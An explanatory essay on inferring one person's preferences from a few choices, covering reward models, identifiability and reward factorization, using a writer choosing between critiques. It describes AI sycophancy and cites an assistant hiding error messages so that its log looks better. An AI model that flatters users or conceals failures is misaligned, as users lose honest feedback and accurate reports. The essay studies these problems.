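# Inferring One Person's Preferences from a Few Interactions, and the Risk of Sycophancy

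## Preferences, evidence of preferences, and sycophancy

Few-shot preference inference means estimating one person's preferences from a handful of choices, ratings or messages. AI assistants do this when they settle on a tone after two or three exchanges with a new user. Recommender systems do it when they pick videos, songs or products for a new customer after a few clicks. The evidence is limited, and most of it consists of approval signals, which are reactions that a system treats as signs of liking, such as a choice between two replies, a thumbs-up, a click or a return visit. People approve of many things that they would not, on reflection, want more of. An assistant that learns from approval may therefore develop sycophancy, which is roughly flattery or agreement when the user needed something else.

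Suppose Ana, a new user, shows an assistant a short story she has written. The assistant twice offers her a pair of critiques, and both times she picks the warmer one. How it should write the next critique depends on what those two choices are evidence of.

### Kinds of preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks X above Y. Ranking a warm critique above a blunt one is a preference in this sense, but simply liking warm critiques is not. Theorists usually assume that rankings are also complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person puts one above the other or holds them equal. It is transitive if someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Real people break these rules.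 For example, if each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so every neighbouring pair ties, but the first and last cups do not. This matters for preference inference because most methods give each option a single score, which presupposes a complete and transitive ranking.

A person may also rank options on only one aspect. Ana could rank the warm critique higher for pleasure and the blunt one higher for usefulness. Her total preference comes from weighing the two aspects, and her choice is evidence of at most that total preference.

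A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from someone's choices. If Ana takes X when she could have taken Y, the observer concludes that she ranks X at least as high as Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference this way and dropping talk of mental states altogether. Most economists have not gone that far, and there are good reasons not to. Choices depend on what people believe they will get as well as on what they want. They also depend on which other options are available. A polite dinner guest may decline the last apple in a bowl but take it if there is an orange beside it, though her taste for apples is the same in both cases. Ana chose between two critiques, and her choice does not establish what she would have done if offered a third.

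A stated preference is what a person says she prefers when asked. One can treat her answer as one more piece of behaviour, or as a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind. Either way, it is evidence of her preferences, and it may conflict with her choices.

None of this shows whether the person would stand by the ranking. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished between manifest and true preferences in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). A person's manifest preferences are the ones her observed behaviour shows, including those that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi later used the terms actual and informed preferences in *Utilities,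 Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), with the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he believes it is better than medicine A. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, which would cure him.

Harsanyi did not mean this as a licence to overrule people. He held to a principle of preference autonomy, under which a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. He recalls that Freud, in his painful last illness, refused strong painkillers because he preferred to think clearly in torment. Another patient might reflect just as carefully and take the drug, and both decisions are acceptable under Harsanyi's theory. So a general belief that writers should want blunt criticism is poor evidence of what Ana would want if she thought it over.

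Nobody can observe an informed preference. Harsanyi calls it a theoretical construct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia says there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from her actual ones and her circumstances. A more modest notion is a reflective preference, which is what the person would still endorse later, when informed and unhurried. This is easier to test, because one can at least ask her again the next week.

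A stable preference is one that the person shows again on other days, in other moods and under other wordings. Its opposite is a reaction to a momentary cue, which is something in one interaction, such as mood, wording or haste, that shapes the reaction but will not last. Harsanyi's discussion of addiction shows that a stable preference may not be one the person endorses on reflection. An addict may choose the drug every day for years and yet, after careful thought, want to be rid of the habit. His seeking medical help is then better evidence of his informed preference than the daily choice. Conversely, someone who asks for gentle treatment in the week after a funeral may never make that request again, yet endorse it for the rest of her life.

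### From choices to scores

To compute with preferences, a system needs numbers. Where a ranking is complete and transitive, one can give each option a score so that the higher score always marks the preferred option. Actual choosers are less regular, and the same person may choose differently when the same pair comes round again. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the usual remedy. Add to each score a random term, which stands for whatever happens to sway a single choice, and suppose that the person picks the option with the higher total. Then assume that the random terms are independent and follow one particular lopsided bell curve, the standard Gumbel distribution. The chance that the person chooses A over B comes out as

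P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, only differences count: add the same amount to every score and no prediction changes.

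Some versions multiply the difference by a number that represents how consistently the person chooses. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use that form but say that it is false of real people. They consider it an optimistic assumption because they expect results in practice to be at least as bad as their model predicts. Their main concern is that people can judge only what they see. In their example, an assistant tries to install software, fails, and hides the error messages, and a user who compares two logs prefers the one that shows no errors. Ana would be in much the same position if a critique did not mention a fault that she had not noticed herself.

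The formula also doesn't specify what the score measures. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examined people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The common assumption is that people prefer the clip that collects more reward while it lasts. The paper proposed instead that they prefer the clip whose decisions are closer to the best available. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The common assumption predicts that people will prefer the first clip, while the paper's alternative predicts that they will prefer the second. In a simple simulated world, the alternative predicted real people's choices better. The preferences a system infers from the same choices therefore depend on which assumption it uses.

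A reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to text. Engineers take a language model, add a small layer that turns a request and a reply into a score, and train it on pairs in which a person chose one reply and rejected the other. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen reply one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored it one point lower. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty.

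In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of replies, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Lambert describes the reward model as at best a proxy for what people want, so developers have to limit this adjustment, or the scores will rise without the replies improving. He also notes that a chosen reply may be incorrect, since the person comparing the two only had to judge it better than the other. The comparisons usually come from many people, so the scores are a poor guide to what someone with unusual tastes prefers.

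For a new user such as Ana, a system has to start with a prior, meaning its beliefs about her before she has made any choices. It usually learns this prior from other users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of earlier users preferred warm critiques by one point and 70% preferred blunt ones by one point. Users who prefer warmth pick the warm critique 73% of the time, and users who prefer bluntness pick it 27% of the time, so a warm pick is about 2.7 times as likely from a user who prefers warmth. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, multiplies the odds that Ana prefers warmth by that figure each time she picks a warm critique. After two such picks, the probability that she prefers warmth rises from 30% to 76%. If only 10% of earlier users had preferred warmth, the same two picks would have raised it to 45%. With so little data, the result depends heavily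 on the prior. If two explanations make the observed choices equally likely, even a large number of such choices won't change their relative odds.

### Fitting a system to one user

Personalization means changing a system's output according to what it knows or guesses about the particular user. One way to do it is to give each user a reward model of her own. Training a separate one from scratch would take far more data than one person supplies, so Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's tastes differ along a small number of dimensions. They represent a user's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions, and for a new user they need to estimate only the weights:

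r(Ana) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Ten responses from a user were enough to personalize a model's replies. In tests with people, the personalized replies beat the default replies of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time. That is a real gain for so little data, but the comparisons measure people's approval at the time, and people might have endorsed different replies a week later.

A method that needs fewer resources is to keep a user profile, a stored summary of the user that the system places in the model's input. Ana's might read "writes fiction, prefers encouraging feedback". Putting earlier conversation into the input unchanged takes even fewer resources, but leaves the model to interpret it. Both methods require the model to extrapolate from old exchanges to a new request, which is difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models can pick the reply that suits a given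 user, found that simply adding a person's past interactions to the input made reward models perform worse than with no history. Ordinary reward models are trained on single requests and replies, so they haven't been trained to use such histories. The benchmark's remedy was a separate planning step that first infers from the history what the person tends to care about.

A model has no history to draw on when a user is new, which engineers call a cold start. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (2025) addresses this by training a model to build a profile of the user during the conversation. One reward is for extracting and updating the user's attributes correctly, and another is for replies that fit the profile so far. The second reward is only as good as the profile, since a reply that matches a mistaken entry about Ana can be wrong for her.

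### What counts as sycophancy

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gathers several definitions of sycophancy. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, described sycophants as people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of the long-term consequences. A later definition by Sharma and colleagues, now popular, covers responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of truth. Cotra's contrast between the short and long term is more useful for Ana, because a judgment about whether a short story's ending works can hardly be true or false in the way that a date can.

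Sycophancy, defined broadly enough to cover both, is agreeing with, praising or mirroring a user when the case calls for correction, qualification or another view. For factual claims, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's claim when it is false. Repeating a true claim is genuine agreement. An assistant that agrees that Canberra is the capital of Australia is not being sycophantic, but one that agrees that it is Sydney may be. The researchers count only cases in which the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question, so that they don't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

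Outside such clear cases, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic if it affirms the user's beliefs, preferences or self-image in place of independent judgement or a correction that was due, even if it contains no factual error. Politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy are not sycophantic on their own, but groundless praise and silence about a mistake can be. By this standard, telling Ana warmly that her ending fails is not sycophantic, but leaving the ending out of a curt critique because she seems proud of it is.

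*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same sycophancy score may be sycophantic for different reasons, one because it tends to seek social approval and the other because it tends to avoid conflict, and that a fix for one may not work for the other.

Whether a critique should dwell on a weak ending depends partly on what the writer wants from it, unlike a factual question such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. This is awkward for personalization, because judging whether a kind reply to Ana is sycophantic requires already knowing something about the preference the assistant is trying to infer.

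### Four readings of Ana's choices

Ana wrote the story and also judges the critiques. Lambert lists as an open question in collecting feedback whether the person who writes a request should also compare the replies, since this may encourage sycophancy. A company training a general model can ask someone else to compare them, but personalizing a model for Ana requires evidence from Ana herself. A critique can be warmer because it is worded gently or because it leaves out faults, and at least four different situations would lead her to pick the warmer critique twice.

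(a) She wants faults named gently. Her preference is about wording, and the next critique should keep every fault and soften the phrasing.

(b) She enjoys praise now but would later wish she had been told the faults, so her manifest preference conflicts with her reflective one. Choices over time show a familiar version of this pattern. A person may take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet already prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. The next critique should tell her the faults, even if she would pick one that praises her.

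(c) She wants encouragement and will still endorse that preference later. Perhaps she writes for pleasure, or knows that a list of faults makes her stop writing. An assistant that insisted on the list would replace her idea of what is good for writers with its own.

(d) She usually wants bluntness but had a bad day. Both picks reflected her mood at the time, and kindness may have been right that evening. If the assistant then stores "prefers encouraging feedback" in her profile, the entry will keep affecting the critiques she receives long after that mood has passed.

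## When choices determine a preference, and when they cannot

Ana's two picks fit all four readings. More picks would test reading (d), because her choices will soon change if she only had a bad day, but they may not help separate (a) from (b). Suppose every warm critique she sees leaves out the faults and every blunt one lists them. A writer who wants gentle wording would pick the warm critique each time, and so would a writer who enjoys praise that she will later regret. Two thousand of these choices would therefore distinguish the two writers no better than two.

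A preference is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one possible answer, apart from differences that change no decision. Having too little data is a different problem. Ana's taste in fonts may be unclear after two choices but become clear after many, whereas her reason for picking warm critiques may stay unclear no matter how many choices she makes.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that more records can't make up for this. Two possible worlds could produce exactly the same records of a person's behaviour, even though a different action would be best for her in each. A method that uses only the records must choose actions at the same rates in both worlds. If it picks the first world's best action 70% of the time, it can pick the second world's best action at most 30% of the time. So it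 is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, and more records of the same kind don't change that. A reliable statement from her, an experiment, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds could still show which world is the real one.

### Ambiguities that do no harm, and ambiguities that variety removes

Some ambiguities don't affect which critique Ana would rather have. Adding a constant to all her scores, or doubling them, leaves their ranking unchanged. Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubled scores do predict more consistent choices, but an observer who doesn't know how consistent Ana is can't tell larger scores from less randomness in how she chooses.

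Other ambiguities disappear when the person faces more varied situations. The assistant could offer Ana two warm critiques, one that lists every fault and one that lists none. She will take the first if she wants faults named gently and the second if she wants praise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of a poker player who calls with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely holding would beat her, but her opponent has been playing with great confidence. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to lose to gain his favor and believe from his confidence that he has the better cards. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. An observer could learn more by watching her play a hand in which she knows his cards.

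That test works only if the observer assumes she acts sensibly on what she knows. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is about what happens without that assumption.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

The argument starts with an observer who already knows the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her further would teach the observer nothing.

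The first premise is that her policy π comes from a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores every action in every situation and represents what she wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π, and it contains all her skill, bias and clumsiness. The observer sees π and wants to know R.

The second premise is a theorem: for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π for every R. This planner is absurd as an account of a person, but no behaviour rules it out. So without some assumption about the planner, Ana's choices are compatible with her wanting anything. Regret is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann, applying an earlier theorem of Everitt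 and colleagues, conclude that whatever an assistant does on her behalf, it can't rule out regret at least half as large as the greatest possible.

Scientists meet this sort of trouble constantly, since infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and their usual answer is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then exhibit three explanations that fit any policy, which they call degenerate:

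- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs the observed policy regardless. Ana wants nothing, and picks warm critiques by rote.
- The reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Ana's only wish is to do exactly what she does.
- The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward. Ana hates everything she does and unfailingly does it.

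All three degenerate explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. If a planner and reward fit the policy, applying the planner to the reward generates the policy. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, and each degenerate explanation consists of that description plus a few lines of code.

Reversing both the reward and the planner works on sensible explanations too. Suppose Ana wants gentle wording and is fairly good at getting it. An explanation in which she wants harsh wording, and is just as good at avoiding what she wants, predicts the same choices and takes about as much code. Adding running time to the measure of simplicity doesn't help. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone or the planner alone doesn't help either, because each degenerate explanation makes one of them trivial.

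The argument has two weaknesses. "About as simple" allows a gap of some fixed size, and the standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so ten extra bits would make it roughly a thousand times less likely. But the programming language determines which explanation gets the shorter program, and the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large, so an advantage gained that way would come from the choice of language.

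The other weak point is the claim that sensible explanations are more complicated than degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a good account would have to quantify both effects. Such details make the account long, but they don't show that a shorter explanation of the same behaviour exists. Human behaviour is complicated too, and its shortest description might be the way a brain actually produces it. Even then, that description need not separate what the person wants from how she pursues it. The one-line theorem doesn't depend on this conjecture.

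### People read one another anyway

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree about it. None of Ana's friends would think that she hates warm critiques and always chooses them by mistake. Behaviour alone can't support such judgments, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must also rely on shared "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Developers can build these assumptions into a system, even though no system could derive them from observation.

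I think of this as a good answer to the degenerate explanations and a poor one to the choice between readings (b) and (c).

People disagree about that choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a separate study, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. One friend may think Ana's wish for encouragement is a weakness she would rather be rid of, while another may think she wants encouragement because she knows it keeps her writing.

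Any assumptions developers choose will also be partly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that every method of inferring goals from behaviour needs a model of how they are related, and that a complete model would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They therefore ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred goals are wrong too. They cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

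### What the decision requires

A system may not need to know everything about a preference to act on it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study preferences that are partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would leave several candidate reward functions. By their test, the data are good enough for a decision exactly when any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also lead to the same decision.

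The assistant's next critique of Ana's work can pass this test even if her preference is uncertain. A gentle list of faults suits her under both (a) and (b), so the assistant can write it without knowing which is true. But it needs to know whether she has the lasting wish for encouragement in (c), because if she does, she won't want a list of faults at all.

Decisions under uncertainty require more information than the order in which a person ranks the outcomes. Suppose that a frank critique has an even chance of being the best or the worst thing for Ana's writing, while a cautious one is sure to fall in between. If the best, middle and worst outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 0 to her, the cautious critique is better, since the frank one averages 1.5. If they are worth 3, 1 and 0, the frank critique is better, though the order of the outcomes is the same.

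A person who sometimes chooses wrongly can reveal more about her preferences than one who never does. If Ana always took the option she ranked higher, her choices would show only the order of her preferences. The frequency of her errors can also show how much she prefers one option to another, if she errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data.

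An ambiguity about someone's preferences can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Suppose a system infers from someone's behaviour that an action with two equally likely outcomes is worth 1 on average. The outcomes might be worth 1 each, or 5 and −3, or −3 and 5. The difference doesn't matter while the chances stay equal. But if the first outcome becomes nine times as likely as the second, the action is worth 1, 4.2 or −2.2 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data about behaviour, the inferred value of an action can be any number once the chances of its outcomes have changed. An assistant that applies what it learned from Ana's short stories to her job applications takes a similar risk.

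None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the test assumes that the planner is known. If the planner is unknown, the candidates include a reward function and its exact opposite, and almost no decision that matters would be the same under both.

### When finitely many choices are enough

Choices can determine a preference under suitable assumptions, some of which economists have worked out. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) begins by warning that it may not be enough to assume the preference is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the options never cause a sudden reversal. Suppose someone always chooses in line with a continuous preference. For any finite number of her choices, an experimenter can find a continuous preference that fits them all. But the experimenter can pick these preferences so that they approach complete indifference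 between all options as the choices accumulate. A preference that perfectly fits a very long record of her choices may therefore not help predict her next one.

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) gives conditions that prevent this. The experiment must eventually include options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and offer every pair of the options it uses. The candidate preferences must be locally strict, which rules out broad patches of indifference. Wherever a person ranks x at least as high as y, some small change to the two must give a pair in which she strictly prefers the first. The set of candidates must also be closed, so that a series of candidates can't approach a preference outside the set. Under these conditions and a technical one on the space of options, all the candidates that fit the choices converge on a single preference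 as the choices accumulate.

A simple case shows what the requirement that the set be closed excludes. Someone prefers more of a good to less, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experiment never offers exactly 0. A rival preference agrees with hers down to some tiny amount and then reverses, so that having none of the good is as desirable as having the maximum. Her choices can never rule out this rival, because the reversal could always lie below the smallest amount she has seen. The assumption that people prefer more to less eliminates it. In the earlier paper, Chambers and colleagues show that assumptions of this kind suffice for bundles of goods and for lotteries over money. They add that such an assumption would be unreasonable for options that differ in kind, such as schools, because everyone would have to agree on a ranking. Critiques of a short story also tend to differ in kind, so the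 same objection applies to them.

People also make mistakes, and the 2019 paper allows for them. The experimenter picks the candidate preference that contradicts the fewest of the observed choices. This estimate approaches the true preference provided that the experimenter draws the pairs at random from the whole range of options, that exact ties almost never come up, and that the person is more likely than not to choose what she prefers. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often she errs, or on which pairs. If the set of candidates is not too rich, the number of comparisons that suffices grows in proportion to

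(1/r²) × ln(1/δ)

where δ is the chance of failure that the experimenter will accept, and r measures how much better the true preference predicts her choices than any clearly different candidate does. Halving r quadruples the number. Demanding more certainty is much cheaper, because δ enters only through a logarithm.

The assumption that people mostly choose what they prefer is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It rules out the possibility that Ana always picks what she hates. But it fails in reading (b) if the aim is to learn what she would endorse on reflection. If she picks the flattering critique over the useful one 80% of the time, the estimate will converge on a preference for flattery and seem more certain as she makes more choices.

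Some systematic errors are easier to handle because they have a known form. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider people who compare short clips of behaviour while holding false beliefs about what would happen next. Their method scores each clip by the reward collected so far plus the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, and fits the two parts separately. For example, someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure may prefer a clip in which it heads left because she wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right. The method attributes her choice to overestimating the reward that would follow from the left edge, rather than to valuing the edge itself. It recovers her goals if a reward function can represent her preferences over whole futures, and if she judges every clip by one consistent picture of what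 follows, in which the effect of the starting point wears off.

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that three other models of imperfectly rational choice are unidentifiable even if the analyst sees a choice from every possible menu. Under the model in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), by contrast, whether choices reveal the underlying preference depends on the kind of menu. Adding a third option always improves the odds of the best option relative to the others, so choices from three options reveal the preference. In the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to larger menus, a third option leaves those odds unchanged.

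### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Two critiques can be hard to choose between because they are equally good, or because the difference is hard to see. If one of them misses a serious flaw in the plot, Ana may need an hour's thought to notice, and she may give it a minute. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this into the model of choice:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ

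The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference between the scores. Here, Δ is the true difference, which the person would find if she considered everything relevant. The attention term β is zero or more and determines how much that difference affects her choice. The default term η covers whatever else influences the choice, such as which reply came first or which has the more familiar format. The formula is a simplification inspired by theories of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. When gathering information takes a lot of effort, β is small.

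Suppose Ana picks warm critiques over blunt ones 73% of the time, which makes the log-odds 1. At least three accounts give exactly that figure:

| Default η | Attention β | True difference Δ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The warm critique is somewhat better for her, and she sees it |
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 | The warm critique is much better, but she barely notices why |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | The blunt critique is better, but habit favours the warm one |

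Repeating the comparison only measures the 73% more precisely. Adding more pairs doesn't reveal the preference either, because any true differences Δ and attention levels β fit the choices perfectly if each pair's default is set to the observed log-odds minus βΔ. A larger reward model doesn't help, because all these explanations give the observed choices the same probability. A prior can favour one of them, but only for reasons other than the choices. If we could assume that there are no defaults and that attention is never zero, the majority choice in each pair would show which option is better, but not by how much.

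Standard methods can get even the ranking of options wrong. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and people pay far more attention when comparing B with C than when comparing the other pairs. Suppose they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks B first. The model must give each option a single score, and B's lopsided win over C pushes its score above A's.

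Data can sometimes reveal this trouble. If each option has a single score, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, and in the example they don't. Xing tested this on 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies. The share of the variation that no set of scores could explain was 4.2%, against an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The excess was statistically significant, though it weakened when Xing counted ties as half-wins. It may also come from pooling different people and requests, with no role for attention. Passing the test would prove little, because a general liking for a familiar format or for flattery can still give log-odds that add up to zero, and that liking then becomes part of each option's estimated worth.

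Low attention also makes learning slow where it remains possible. Xing takes the easiest case, in which there is no default and the learner already knows β, and asks how many choices it takes to tell a true difference of δ from one of −δ. With attention low, the chance of choosing the better option is about 1/2 + βδ/4, so the learner is trying to tell a slightly loaded coin from one loaded the other way. The number of tosses this takes grows with the inverse square of the bias. For a chance of error of at most α, the number of choices n must satisfy

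n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

With α at 5% and δ at 1, at least 4 choices are needed at full attention (β = 1) and at least 324 at a tenth of that attention (β = 0.1), while no number is enough at zero attention (β = 0). This bound applies to every method. It is a reason to prefer a few comparisons that Ana considers carefully over many that she skims.

Evidence other than the choices themselves can help distinguish a close comparison from a hidden difference. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times gave some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) argues that developers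 should record response times, which standard preference datasets for language models leave out. However, judging angles is very different from judging prose, and a slow answer may only mean that the person was interrupted.

### Where the missing assumptions come from

Xing's result concerns choices that a system only records. Kristensen and Zhu (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about a related family of models in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*. An analyst can recover the systematic parts of both the payoffs and the cost of information if the observed circumstances vary enough and some of them affect only one part of the model. Without such restrictions, an analyst who knows little about the model's structure can learn very little.

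An assistant can create some of these circumstances itself. Suppose Ana picks the warm critique 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are about 1.5 and −0.5. If position is the only source of the default, then η + βΔ = 1.5 and −η + βΔ = −0.5, so η is 1 and βΔ is 0.5. She favours the warm critique, though much less than one would infer from the 82% alone. Giving her more time to read could then show how far her choices depend on attention. But swapping the order removes only a default that comes from position, not the pleasure of being praised, which comes from the text wherever it appears.

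The assumptions differ in where they come from and in how far anyone can check them. The designer of a comparison can make order unrelated to quality by randomizing it. Psychologists can describe the form of common errors, and experiments can test those descriptions. Assumptions about which preferences are plausible may come from knowledge of the subject or from other users, and sometimes the data can refute them. Chambers and colleagues show that if no preference of the assumed kind lies behind a person's choices, a long enough record of those choices may be inconsistent with every preference of that kind. Ana's choices between critiques can't show whether her pleasure in praise is a mistake about her own good or part of it, because they fit either answer. Other people's opinions about writers can't settle the question for her either, so the evidence has to include what she says when she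 has had time to think.

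## What a handful of answers can tell

Ana is more likely to answer five questions about critiques than two thousand. With only five answers, a system has to deal with ambiguities that more answers would resolve, as well as some that would remain however many she gave. To do this, it uses other people's choices to learn which differences in taste to look for and what to assume about Ana until she gives reason to think otherwise.

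### Cold start

Recommender systems faced the cold-start problem, how to serve a new user with no history, before AI assistants did. If a film site has 1,000 users and 10,000 films, a table with a row for each user and a column for each film has 10 million cells. Most are empty because most people have rated only a few films, and a new user's row is completely empty. The site can recommend popular films to her, but that ignores how she differs from the average user.

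Matrix factorization fills the gaps by assuming that tastes differ in only a few ways. Each film gets a short list of numbers, which might stand for how slow, violent or funny it is. Each user gets a matching list for how much she likes each quality. To predict a rating, the site multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, so nobody has to name the qualities. With five qualities, the algorithm needs five numbers for each user and each film, or 55,000 in all, instead of 10 million.

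By the time a new user arrives, the site has already estimated the films' numbers from other people's ratings, so it only has to estimate her five numbers. After she has rated six or seven films, it can guess how she would rate thousands she has never seen, using information that comes almost entirely from other people.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method for users who have only chosen between pairs of items, and adapts it to language models. For a language model, an item is a request together with a reply. A table can have a column for each film but not for each possible reply, because a language model builds text from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000 word pieces and the possible replies are far too many. A neural network therefore has to compute a reply's qualities from its text.

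### Reward factorization, step by step

Reward factorization, which scores a reply by a weighted sum of base reward functions, applies the film site's trick to replies. In compact form, a user u values a reply y to a request x at

r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) lists the reply's scores on the base functions, called its features, and λ_u lists the user's weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that the user picks reply A over reply B are λ_u · d, where d is A's features minus B's.

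Suppose we score critiques on two features, gentle wording and coverage of faults. A warm critique that omits the faults scores (1, 0), and a blunt one that lists them scores (0, 1). If Ana's weights are 1 for gentleness and 0.5 for coverage, the log-odds that she picks the warm critique are 0.5, a chance of 62%. Weights of 3 and 2.5 give the same chance, so we can learn only the difference between her two weights from choices like this one.

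The first step is to learn φ from many users. This is hard because the features and the weights are both unknown, and a bad estimate of one makes the estimate of the other worse. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, starts from a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of replies, and a 1 or 0 for each choice. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and these provide starting values for the features and weights. Training then adjusts both together to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, training was unstable, and it could double every feature and halve every weight without changing any prediction.

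This step works only if different people judge the same pairs of replies, since otherwise it's impossible to tell whether two users disagree or just saw different replies. Most public datasets have little overlap of this kind, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to rely mainly on users simulated by a language model.

The second step fits a new user's weights. The features are now fixed, so this is ordinary logistic regression, a standard way to find the weights that best explain a series of yes-or-no outcomes. It has a single best solution, and there are only a few weights to find.

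The third step is to choose the next pair to show her. PReF looks for the pair whose outcome it is least sure about, given everything she has answered. For a pair with feature difference d, its uncertainty is proportional to

√(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ

The sum runs over the pairs she has already judged, p is the predicted chance of her choice in each, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Each answer adds to H along the direction in which the two options differed, and so lowers the uncertainty in that direction. An answer that was easy to predict adds little, because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1.

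In the example, Ana's first pair has d = (1, −1). With β at 0.1, her answer cuts the squared uncertainty about pairs of that kind by about two thirds, but does not reduce the uncertainty about the sum of her weights. So the method next offers a pair that differs along (1, 1), such as a gentle critique that lists every fault and a harsh one that lists none. Together, the two kinds of pair determine both weights. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, 15 pairs chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

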